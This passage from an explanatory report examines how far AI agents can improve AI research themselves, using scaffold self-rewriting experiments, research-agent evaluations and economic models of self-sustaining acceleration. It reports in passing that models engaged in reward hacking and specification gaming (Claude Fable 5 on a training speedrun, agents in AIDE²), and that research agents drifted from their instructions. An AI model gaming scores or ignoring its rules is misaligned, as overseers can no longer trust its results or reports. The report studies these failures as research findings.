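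METR called this "somewhat of a puzzle", because AI systems had improved on the best known solutions to several optimisation problems at little cost. People may have spent far more on using AI to find vulnerabilities than to speed up chess programs. Some of these programs may also have few easy improvements left, because enthusiasts have worked on them for years.

Secrecy is another plausible explanation. A company that finds a cheaper way to train models has good reason not to publish it, and Anthropic has deliberately limited how much the public version of Fable 5 helps with developing frontier language models. The discoveries companies announce are often narrow. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for better algorithms, made one important operation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%.

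## How far do AI agents get when they run the improvement loop themselves?

Inside AI companies, people and agents work on the same projects, so it is hard to tell how much the agents could do alone. Several teams have built small versions of the improvement loop that agents run with little or no help. In these experiments, agents improved their own scaffolds and beat people at research tasks with a fixed score. They did much worse when they had to judge which experiments were worth running or when to abandon an idea. There is little evidence so far that an agent improved this way gets better at making further improvements.

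### Agents that rewrite their own scaffold

A scaffold is ordinary code, so a coding agent can edit its own. An agent proposes a change to the scaffold, and a program runs the changed agent on a set of tasks and scores the results. The loop keeps the change if the score is good enough, and the next round starts from a version it has kept. The language model's weights, the tasks and the scoring normally stay the same throughout.

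The idea of AI that improves itself is older than language models. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, could change its own code only after proving mathematically that the change would help. Such proofs are rarely possible for real software, so a later system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, tests each change instead. The Chinese blogger 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, describes how it works. The system keeps an archive of agents, picks one, and has that agent read its own source code and failure records before rewriting itself. It then tests the new version on coding benchmarks and adds it to the archive if it runs. Even low-scoring agents stay in the archive, because their descendants sometimes score well.

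The score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%, but it reached only 39% when the agent proposing the changes was kept fixed. So 11 of the 30 points gained came from having a better improver. That makes sense for this system, because the benchmark measured coding and editing an agent's code is also a coding task.

Skill at fixing bugs only indirectly measures skill at AI research. Weco, a start-up that develops research agents, therefore selected directly for research performance in AIDE², released in July 2026. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives some code, a measurable goal and a fixed budget, and tries to improve the code. The tasks include training models, solving optimisation puzzles and improving the scaffolds of other agents. In the outer loop, another agent reads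 the research agent's code and past results and rewrites it.

The grade for each new version of the research agent is its average score on data it never sees. The outer loop keeps a version only if its grade beats the best so far. Hiding the data makes it harder to win by cheating, and the fixed budget keeps a version from winning by spending more. The outer agent used Claude Opus 4.7 throughout, and the research agent used the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash.

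In eight days, AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of Weco's production agent, which its engineers had developed over two years. The run started from a stripped-down version of an older Weco agent, so some of the gain may have come from rediscovering improvements that people had already made. But the final agent also matched or beat the production agent on four benchmarks that weren't used to select the rewrites. One of these, improving the accuracy of a physics-based weather model's forecasts, was unlike anything in the run.

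The changes were sensible engineering. The first version always built on its best solution so far and sent the model the entire history at every step. The final version kept several strategies going at once and tried a different one on the best solution every five steps. It also sent the model only a short summary, which made the typical prompt 7 to 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark. One rewrite fixed a scoring script that had failed every test case whenever one crashed. Reward hacking on a separate set of tasks fell from 55% to 32%, although the loop had not selected for that.

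### Was the improved agent a better improver?

An agent that does better research isn't necessarily better at redesigning research agents. The survey *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the main distinction between repeated and recursive improvement. A system could keep producing better agents for some time without changing how it produces them.

Weco tested for this with what it calls the ignition test. It took the version that AIDE² had kept at step 47 and tried to improve it further. That version directed the rewriting in three runs, and the production agent did so in three others. After 50 steps, the average grades were 0.780 and 0.782, respectively. The self-improved agent came close to its final grade after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the production agent. That speed would be an advantage if more runs confirmed it. With three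 runs on each side, Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive, and they say a definitive test would cost too much.

The similar final grades may reflect a ceiling. The original run, with the production agent in charge, had also finished at 0.778. We would expect this if the fixed model and tasks limited the grade, whichever agent made the changes. Improvements also became rarer, with five in the first 47 steps and two in the remaining 52. However, two further runs kept only two and four changes, so the number of kept changes varies a lot by chance. The grades are also noisy, so the loop can keep a useless change after a lucky score and build on it.

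According to 卡皮巴拉在硅谷, Weco distinguishes four levels of self-improvement. At level 0, agents can run the loop, but human engineers make faster progress. At level 1, the loop is better value than human engineering. Level 2 requires the improved agent to be a better improver, and level 3 requires progress to keep speeding up on the same budget. Weco claims only level 1 for AIDE², and self-sustaining acceleration would need something like level 3.

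### Why gains shrink when the model stays the same

If a score can't exceed 1 and an agent starts at 0.7, its future gains can total at most 0.3, so they must eventually shrink. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) build on this in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*. They argue that an agent revising its own work levels off as long as the set of changes it can make stays fixed. A new tool can enlarge that set. For example, an agent might write a script to check patches it couldn't check before. But the paper assumes that a model with fixed weights has a final limit that no scaffold can raise.

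Running more agents in parallel doesn't raise this limit either. Picking the best of several answers is faster, but it can do no better than the best agent could. A majority vote could do better if the agents failed on different tasks. But in a test by Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues with 30 agents built on two Claude models, more than half of the agents failed on 23 of the 55 tasks, and there was at least one task that none of them solved.

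They also gave agents four rounds to fix each of 55 bugs from a smaller version of SWE-bench. For the stronger model, the average gain in the share of tests passed fell from 0.156 in the first revision to 0.068 in the next and 0.029 in the last. Part of that fall occurred because the tasks still unsolved after each round were the harder ones, not because the agents had reached a ceiling.

The same pattern appeared in 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a software company. In 70% of the sessions with more than one commit, the commits got smaller as the session went on. On average, each commit was about 0.77 times as large as the one before. But human programmers' commits also shrank in 9,395 sessions from before AI tools, with each commit averaging 0.86 times the size of the previous one. People and agents both make the large changes first and the small corrections afterwards, so shrinking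 edits may only mean that the job is nearly done.

None of these agents rewrote their own scaffolds, so the data offer little evidence on whether doing so would help them escape the plateau. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues have proposed, but not run, a more informative experiment that would give one model a series of increasingly capable scaffolds. The last scaffold could write new tools and keep them for later rounds. If the model kept solving new tasks only with that last scaffold, a growing scaffold could postpone the plateau without any change to the model.

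Even a firm limit on how far scaffolds can improve would not by itself stall AI development, since companies keep replacing the model inside them. The scaffold loop would then depend on a larger loop, in which AI helps train new weights. That loop is much too expensive for outside researchers to run from start to finish.

### 123 rounds with a kitchen robot

In *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026), coding agents spent several weeks improving the software of a simulated household robot that had to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge. The agents watched the robot fail, wrote new skills or installed other AI models, and tested every change in simulation. Over 123 rounds, they steadily produced improvements that passed their tests, but the robot never completed the task.

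The loop worked well on one early problem. The jars were initially out of the robot's sight, but the agents first tried to improve its object recognition. After Wang changed the feedback to show that the target was outside every camera's view, an agent requested a model for choosing viewpoints, found a bug in the one it received, and built a skill for looking around. By round 16 the robot was searching for jars it couldn't see.

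The agents couldn't get the robot to identify the top shelf reliably. Its vision software could find shelves but couldn't distinguish the top one from the others. The agents could edit code but couldn't replace that software with a different kind of model, so they wrote rules about edges and recesses. One skill grew to about three thousand lines with 33 adjustable thresholds, and it still failed whenever the viewpoint changed. When Wang showed four recorded camera views to a small vision-language model, it found the top shelf in every one. Agents later installed models of this type at a person's suggestion, but the robot's program never called them.

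Long tasks also make it hard to learn about the later steps. In Wang's model,

gain in task success = chance of reaching the step × improvement in that step × chance of completing the rest

If a robot's task has 15 steps that each succeed 80% of the time, the robot completes the whole task in 3.5% of attempts. Raising the tenth step's success rate to 90% adds less than half a percentage point to the overall rate, and only 13% of attempts reach that step, so the agents see little evidence about it. In the real experiment, more than half of the attempts at the fridge task failed at the first step, and nearly all the accepted changes concerned perception, which comes first.

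Wang concludes that a loop makes cumulative progress only if the feedback identifies the real cause of a failure, the agents can change that cause, and the tests can distinguish a better version from a worse one. The agents' coding ability was rarely the problem. Wang switched from GPT-5.6 Sol to the stronger GPT-6 Astra after round 75, though at a lower reasoning setting, and the robot still failed. People also made 113 repairs to the agents' tests, memory and instructions, about two for every change the loop accepted.

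This was one experiment without a control group, and robots are a hard case. In software, a failing test often identifies the fault, the fix is usually in code the agent can edit, and rerunning the test takes little time. Making a training program faster has all these advantages. Finding out why a model behaves as it does is more like the top-shelf problem, because an agent that relies on a wrong measurement can pursue the wrong explanation for a long time.

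### Research with a fixed score

Anthropic gives each new model it releases a program that trains a small AI model, and asks the new model to make the program run as fast as possible without failing any checks. Anthropic reports an average speed-up of about 3 times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52 times for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person takes four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

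The speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the original program is, so Anthropic warns against expecting anything similar in real training. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a test with much less room for improvement, in which models tried to beat the 1.98-second record in one of the small-model training contests described earlier. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve on the record program, so the testers gave them an older, slower one. The newer Claude Fable 5 beat the record, but it also did the most specification gaming, another name for reward hacking. Progress on tasks of this kind had therefore not levelled off by mid-2026, even where little room remained.

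In another project, Anthropic's agents also chose the methods. The problem was how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one, which matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had agents propose ideas, run experiments and build on the results. The score was

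gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

where the ceiling is how well the student does when it learns from correct answers. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 70% has recovered half of the gap.

Two researchers spent seven days refining four of the most promising published methods and recovered 23% of the gap. According to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, the agents recovered 97% after five more days and 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that shared a forum and could use a server that scored their results, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*.

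If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, the agents had about seven times as many hours. The agents were still cheap at $22 an hour, so the extra time is an advantage of using them rather than a flaw in the comparison. A more serious limitation is that their method did not carry over cleanly to the models that Anthropic sells. The experiment used two small models, and the agents may have found something that suited those models or that test. People had also chosen the problem and how to score it.

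Anthropic's later *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports better results with a large model. Claude Sonnet 5 looked for ways to correct bad behaviour in an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours it had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Its best solution needed only about 2,000 training examples. Most of its methods were refinements of published ones, and for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), 98% of its proposals used the same known technique. Agents can produce useful results at full scale when they have a score to improve and published methods to build on.

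### Research without a fixed score

Many research questions have no score that an agent can improve step by step. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on such questions using what they call shadow evaluations. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents could not have seen the answers, and asked the papers' authors to grade the attempts. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a prediction model's input data no longer resemble the data it was built for.

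Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on Claude Opus 4.8, a separate computing budget, and full internet access. The agents completed all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty servers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

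The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a six-point scale. They found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own, but the agents dropped those ideas after weak tests and then wrote papers about why nothing had worked. One author, Viet Nguyen, objected that a few failed attempts did not show that no method could succeed. Kirgis and colleagues identified five recurring failures.

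| Failure | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Poor judgement of what counts as good research | Drew broad conclusions from small, artificial or hand-picked data |
| Uncreative responses to problems | Met criticism of the design by adding caveats and narrowing their claims |
| Failure to backtrack | Gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never started afresh |
| Poor awareness of resources | Finished with more than half of their model budget unspent |
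| Instruction drift | Gradually ignored rules on exploration time and length |

The agents could also ask AI reviewers for comments. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the same objections as the human authors. But it listed fatal objections alongside minor ones, and the agents treated them all as equally important. If AI reviewers can reliably recognise good research, companies could use their verdicts to train agents to do better research. Both papers were bad, though, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewer would have recognised a good one.

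Before the main runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the agents' scaffold using records of earlier failures. The model made sweeping changes based on single examples and fixed none of the main problems. AIDE² had succeeded at a similar task, but it tested every change against a score, and Fable 5 had no such score to use. Anthropic's limits on Fable 5's help with AI research also make the comparison a little unfair.

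Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the team's leaders were known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. The agents had to hand in a paper and could not report failure instead. But the low scores, the authors' detailed objections and the published records make it unlikely that bias explains the result. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* gives the team's plain-language account.

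When the team repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's scaffold, most of the failures recurred. This agent mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending all $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. It found real data, however, whereas the other agents had mostly used artificial data. In the pilot runs, agents that did not reason at length before acting did worse than those in the main experiment, so more capable models may well do better.

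A single round of shadow evaluations shows what agents could not do in mid-2026. Showing that their ability has stalled would take repeated tests with newer models and new papers. Kirgis and colleagues planned to run more evaluations with stronger models, including Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5.

Two studies from October 2026 give some idea of later progress. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), agents wrote follow-ups to 15 recent papers in the computational and physical sciences. The original authors supplied the direction, so weak ideas can't explain a poor result. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reports that nine agents produced 135 papers and that none passed all three stages of grading. Only 21 passed the first stage, which checks, among other things, whether the reported numbers match the recorded results. The grading was strict, since one failed criterion was enough to fail a stage. The judge was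 also GPT-6 Astra rather than a scientist. Still, so many failures at the first stage suggest that agents struggle with careful reporting as well as creativity.

In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents chose their own questions. Two AI reviewers gave the five resulting papers average overall scores of 5.4 and 4.1 out of 10. They rated correctness at 4.4 and 3.8 out of 5, but novelty at only 3.0 and 2.2. In 19 of the 20 reviews, they thought a reader could have partly predicted the main answer from the study's design. These reviews were milder than the shadow evaluations, but AI reviewers may be more lenient than experts who have spent months on the same question.

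It is also unclear how much AI development depends on open-ended research. Anthropic argues that ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It says Claude does this well. On this view, AI could speed up development a great deal even if people still had to choose the direction. Kirgis and colleagues accept that open-ended research may not be essential. But someone still has to decide which of many possible fixes to try, and how well models make that choice is a separate question.

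### Choosing the next experiment

Anthropic tested this kind of judgement using sessions in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a wrong turn, gave models everything up to that point, and had them propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then compared each proposal with the researcher's choice. It rated the model's proposal better 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

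With 129 moments, each percentage could be off by eight or nine points by chance. The increase is probably real, because all the models faced the same moments, but its size is uncertain. Anthropic had chosen moments when the researchers did badly, so the percentages don't mean that Claude had better judgement than the researchers. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's next step was strong, the judge preferred the model's suggestion only about 20% of the time.

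We can combine the two results to see what they would mean in everyday work. Suppose a share w of a researcher's decisions are like the bad ones and the rest are like the good ones. The model's suggestion is then better in

0.64w + 0.20(1 − w)

of all cases, which is more than half only if w is above 68%. Few researchers at a leading company can be wrong that often. This calculation is probably too hard on the model, however, because the judge knew that the researcher's good choices had worked and could not see how the model's alternatives would have turned out. A model that only warned researchers about likely wrong turns could also be useful without being a better researcher. Its value would depend on how well it recognised those moments, which Anthropic did not test.

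*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) avoided the problem of hindsight by running every experiment the models proposed. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, read seven new papers on language processing. For each paper, each model proposed five small experiments, predicted the results and ranked the experiments by how worthwhile they seemed. Each model did this once as a single agent and once as a team. Other agents then ran the experiments, and three AI auditors judged the results.

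Of the 415 experiments, the auditors and separate novelty judges rated 194 as sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of these also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed two thirds of these 73, while reviewers more often recommended larger follow-up studies for the proposals of Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. The models often proposed similar experiments. For one paper, the four larger models all listed the same check first, both as single agents and as teams.

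The models were less good at choosing among their own ideas. Their top choice matched the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would have, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than the first experiment the model had written down. As far as Kanke could measure, the agents' predictions were no more accurate than those of a fresh copy of the same model that had seen only the paper and the proposals, so their extra reading and searching brought no clear improvement.

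These results come from only seven papers, and AI models made all the quality judgements. They also show that the latest models can generate worthwhile experiments in large numbers, which the shadow evaluations gave little reason to expect. Companies seem cautious about going further. Kanke cites a METR assessment of four leading AI companies, which found no sign that any of them relied on agents to decide what to research or how to spend money.

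Poor ranking matters more when experiments need more chips and time. Kanke's experiments took at most 45 minutes on a single chip, so a company could run all five and ignore the ranking. It can't do that with experiments that occupy thousands of chips for weeks. At that scale, agents that produce more ideas but can't tell which are best mostly give people more proposals to choose from.

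## When does the feedback sustain itself, and when does it fade?

AI can speed up AI research a great deal without starting a self-sustaining acceleration. The acceleration sustains itself only if each improvement in AI adds enough research capacity to make up for the easy ideas it used up. Cunningham and eight other economists turned this requirement into a condition with measurable parts. In September 2026, they estimated that the feedback was still too weak to meet the condition, though it was getting stronger.

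### Why steady progress takes more and more research

Their model starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain economic growth. In the AI version, the thing that grows is algorithmic efficiency, A, which doubles when developers need half as much training computation to reach the same capability. By one simple measure, the training needed to match OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019, better methods raised efficiency 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. Jones's equation can be written as

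efficiency gained per year = L^λ × A^s

where L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ is below one if extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent s is the self-feedback elasticity, the percentage by which the yearly gain changes when existing efficiency rises by 1%.

Suppose s is 0.4. When efficiency doubles, the same researchers add about 1.3 times (2^0.4) as much efficiency per year as before. But the total is now twice as large, so the growth rate falls by about a third. It would hold steady only if s were one. In industries from farming to semiconductors, economists have found values well below one, so steady growth required ever more research.

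### Adding AI to the research

AI adds a second route from past progress to future progress. Better methods produce a more capable model from the same chips, and the more capable model does more research. Cunningham and colleagues call this the core feedback loop. If a 1% rise in efficiency raises capability by c%, and a 1% rise in capability raises research output by r%, the loop contributes r × c. The acceleration is then self-sustaining if

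s + r × c > 1

For example, let s be 0.4 and c be 0.8. If r is 0.5, the total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, and growth fades. If r is 0.9, the total is 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.12, and growth accelerates. The table shows how long each doubling of efficiency takes in both cases if the first takes a year.

| | Total elasticity | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 0.4 | 5.3 years | 42 years |
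| Weaker loop | 0.8 | 21 months | 3.5 years |
| Stronger loop | 1.12 | 8.6 months | 5.7 months |

Even the weaker loop is very useful, since the tenth doubling takes 3.5 years instead of 42. The two loops are hard to tell apart early on, because the second doubling takes 14 months in one and 11 in the other. Companies also keep adding staff and chips, which could hide the fading for years.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, arrives at a very similar condition in a different way. He points out that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient for a self-amplifying loop. Extra money and chips produce improvements sooner, but they also use up the easy ideas sooner, so they can speed up progress without changing whether the loop amplifies itself.

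Full automation does not guarantee acceleration either. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes a version of the model in which AI does all the research, so the amount of labour equals the number of chips multiplied by A. The total elasticity is then s + λ. With s at 0.4, growth accelerates if λ is 0.8 but fades if λ is 0.5. A company could therefore automate all its research and still see progress slow if its AI researchers mostly had the same ideas.

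### Fifteen percent per point

To compare the condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues measured capability on the ECI and rearranged the condition into three factors:

return to research × research effort added per ECI point × ECI points added by efficiency > 1

They put the first factor at one. Efficiency had roughly tripled every year, and they assumed that research effort, which combines people and computing power, had tripled too, so 1% more effort eventually produced about 1% more efficiency. They used 6.5 for the third factor, so each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the ECI. The second factor then has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, for the feedback to sustain itself.

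At the threshold where the feedback sustains itself, a model that scores one point higher raises research effort by 15%, which eventually raises efficiency by about 15%, and that adds about one more point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached this threshold if switching models had made its research 15% more productive.

The actual figure seems to have been lower, at about 9% per point. When Anthropic launched its first coding agent alongside Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, there was no firm evidence that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by spring 2026 Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold uplift, which works out to about 9% per point because 4^(1/16) is about 1.09. The best ECI score has been rising by about 14 points a year. At that pace, 9% per point makes research about 3.3 times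 as productive every year, compared with about seven times at 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues thought the fourfold uplift was very likely an overestimate. Kwa's (2026) estimate of about 2.5 would give 6% per point instead of 9%. The staff were also describing their own work, but the model uses the combined effect on people and experiments. If the two count equally, a fourfold gain in labour only doubles research effort, which would give about 4% per point. However, if the effect is growing, as Cunningham and colleagues think, an average since early 2025 understates its current value. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

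The 15% threshold is just as uncertain as the 9% figure. One estimate has efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions behind such estimates can change them by nearly a factor of ten. Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent running coding models had risen 100-fold in six months.

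| Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times | 15% |
| 10 times | 3 times | 7% |
| 3 times | 5 times | 23% |

In the second row, a gain of 9% per point would be enough. The conclusion that the loop was too weak in 2026 therefore depends on two growth rates that outsiders can't measure well.

Studies from before coding agents imply that one ECI point is worth about as much as running 15 to 30% more copies of the AI. One more point would therefore add 15 to 30% to a company's research effort if AI workers made up all of it, but only 3 to 6% if they made up a fifth. A company that spends its money well will spend most on the inputs that matter most, so the share of its research budget that goes to running AI researchers indicates their importance. By this reasoning, that share would have to be at least half to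 reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues had no figures for it but guessed that it was still small compared with spending on staff and experiments.

### What METR's November findings change

Cunningham and colleagues wrote before METR estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. Cotra roughly converted that estimate into a tenfold uplift in research labour. Replacing four with ten in the calculation gives 10^(1/16), or just over 15% per point, which is right at the threshold.

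But by October Anthropic had better models than Opus 4.8, so we have to spread the uplift over more points. If the best models gained 14 points a year from February 2025, they had gained about 23 by October 2026, and a tenfold uplift is 10.5% per point. If labour is only half of research effort, the uplift per point is 5%.

The gain over the most recent points matters more than the average gain. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift in March 2026 and close to tenfold in the autumn, a 2.5-fold rise over roughly eight points, or about 12% per point. Both polls are rough evidence, and the 12% falls by about half if labour is half of research effort. METR's findings therefore suggest that the feedback grew stronger during 2026, but not that it passed the threshold. Tadepalli's objection matters here because, under the condition, progress that came from additional chips does not count as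 AI's contribution.

### Too few chips

If computing power for experiments is scarce, more capable AI researchers may have little to do while they wait for results. Two of Cunningham's co-authors, Whitfill and Wu, examined this problem in 2025. Its severity depends on how well research labour can substitute for experiments, measured by the same kind of elasticity of substitution that Kwa used for code. Suppose labour and experiments start out equally important and the number of chips is fixed.

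| Increase in research labour | Research effort if substitution is hard (σ = 0.5) | Research effort if it is easier (σ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 times | 1.98 times | 10 times |

In the first case AI labour can at most double research effort, so the feedback soon dies out, but in the second there is no such limit. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the true value from changes in the relative cost of researchers and chips, but their results were inconclusive.

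Companies use a lot of chips for experiments. One estimate is that only 10% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, found similar proportions at Chinese companies after MiniMax and Z.ai went public. The rest is used for testing ideas, but also for generating training data and training models that the companies never release. Better researchers could get more out of this computing power by choosing experiments well and running them at a smaller scale. That would postpone the bottleneck, but it would take the judgement that agents have so far lacked.

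METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica. This is some of the best evidence against an early stall, because METR saw internal data. However, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted that analysis. Anthropic was also adding chips throughout, so its experience can't show how fast research would go with a fixed supply.

That supply may soon grow more slowly. Epoch AI explains that Anthropic and OpenAI have expanded their computing power faster than the world total has grown. But once the leading companies hold a large share of the world's AI chips, which may happen within a few years, their growth will depend on how fast manufacturers can make more. Spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so further acceleration would require dramatic economic changes.

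Training also needs chips, and some better methods help only in large-scale training. Cunningham and colleagues cite Gundlach and others, who estimated that efficiency in the first stage of training improved 1.5-fold a year for small models but 2.5-fold for the largest. Over five years, those rates compound to about 8-fold and 98-fold. If much of the measured progress came from training ever larger models, holding training compute fixed would slow progress, and the 15% threshold would be too low. Kaplan's account of the Claude models of 2026 is some evidence against this, since it implies that capability rose without enormous final training runs.

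Better models also earn more revenue, which buys computing power for the next ones. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop can sustain an acceleration even if the research loop is too weak to do so alone. Todd calculates that Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81-fold in the first three months of 2026, but he thinks this is unlikely to last because there isn't enough computing power to serve that many customers. The economic loop is also slower than the research loop, and political opposition can obstruct it. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first quarter of 2026.

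### Running out of data

Most of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better data. The researcher Beren Millidge argues this, and Epoch AI considers it possible. Improving the data includes removing poor text from the material that models first learn from, and buying or building practice tasks for later training. If better data does explain most of the gains, AI that invents new algorithms would speed up the smaller part of the work.

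Companies can probably gain only once from removing poor text, but they can keep adding practice tasks, which AI can help to write. A reader of Lambert's essay in Interconnects argued that models can create almost unlimited useful data in mathematics, and that coding would follow. This is plausible where a computer can check the answers. But as Anthropic's flawed training environments showed, training could get worse if the supply of data grows faster than anyone can vet it. Data is therefore more likely to limit progress in skills that are hard to score than in coding.

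### Judgement and the cost of checking

Part of what AI contributes never reaches the next model. An agent's idea may fail a review, wait for a person to read it, or turn out to be a false gain. Burtsev includes this loss in what he calls the recursive reproduction number:

R = share of the gain that survives × gain in research productivity / increase in difficulty

Each improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle if R is above one, and to a smaller one if R is below one. Suppose one step up in capability could raise research productivity by 30% but makes further progress 20% harder. If 80% of the potential productivity gain survives, R is 0.8 × 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.2. If only 60% survives, R is 0.9. The same models can therefore produce growing improvements at a company that checks their work well and shrinking ones at a company that doesn't.

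Loose tests, reward hacking and hasty reviews lower the share of the AI's work that survives. Burtsev expects that share to depend on how much work passes through the system, so it may fall when agents produce changes faster than people can review them. But people can stay in the loop without stopping the feedback, as long as they evaluate and integrate the AI's work efficiently.

Human judgement is also scarce because people can think of only so many tasks for agents. Lambert describes a researcher who gains a lot from three or four agents working on different parts of a problem. Some people can still benefit from 30 or 40, but hardly anyone could come up with 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks a day. He therefore expects the final limits to be the intuition of the best few researchers and the time it takes to run experiments. Agents that think up their own tasks would remove the first limit, but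 if they mostly repeat each other, as Lambert expects, λ in Jones's equation is low.

The experiments with research agents partly support him, since Kanke's agents often repeated each other and ranked their own ideas poorly. There is therefore more direct evidence that human judgement is a bottleneck than that data is. But Claude's suggestions on Anthropic's test of researchers' wrong turns improved noticeably within five months. A bottleneck that eases that quickly would delay self-sustaining acceleration rather than prevent it.

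A company's improvements can also return to it through its competitors. Suppose that, at either of two companies, each unit of improvement leads to 0.7 units of further improvement at that company and 0.4 units at the other, which copies or builds on it. Neither company's loop is self-amplifying on its own, but together they have an R of 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1, so the industry's loop is self-amplifying. Companies weaken this effect when they keep their methods secret, as Anthropic's redactions were meant to do.

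### How a growth spurt can end

AI is likely to improve some parts of model training much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues show that this can cause a "growth spurt", in which progress meets the condition for acceleration only for a while.

Suppose AI can cut the cost of 95% of the computation that goes into a model, and nobody finds a way to improve the other 5%. AI takes a year to halve the cost of that 95%. Each further halving takes 20% less time than the one before, because each improvement helps with the next.

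| Halving of AI's part | Time taken | Overall efficiency afterwards | Overall growth at a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 1.9 times | 1.9-fold |
| Second | 9.6 months | 3.5 times | 2.1-fold |
| Fourth | 6.1 months | 9.1 times | 2.3-fold |
| Sixth | 3.9 months | 15 times | 1.9-fold |
| Eighth | 2.5 months | 19 times | 1.4-fold |

For almost three years, overall progress speeds up. About a year later it is slower than at the start, even though AI is improving its own part faster than ever. Overall efficiency can never pass 20 times its original level, because AI does not improve the other 5% of the work. Anyone who measured only the first three years, or only the tasks AI is good at, would see no sign of the stall.

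Some improvements also have limited room to grow. If the programs that run a model's calculations already use half of a chip's theoretical speed, perfecting them can only double their speed. AI agents are well suited to improving these programs because a computer can time them, so this work may supply much of the early acceleration before the gains run out. Changes to a model's basic design have more room for improvement but take longer and cost more to evaluate. The acceleration would continue if AI learned to make those changes too, or if a discovery made a new set of easy improvements possible.

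The loop may also continue even if gains stay confined to narrow skills. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broader ones that most of the economy needs. Only the narrow ones have to improve for algorithmic progress to accelerate. AI could then advance very quickly in coding, mathematics and other work that a computer can check, while improving much more slowly at messier jobs. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. METR's finding, which covers only well-specified tasks, is compatible with both possibilities.

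A narrow acceleration would slow down if better algorithms eventually depended on broad skills, such as deciding which line of research is worth years of work. It could also broaden if, for example, an agent trying only to raise a benchmark score discovered a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help them with almost everything.

### How fast, and for how long

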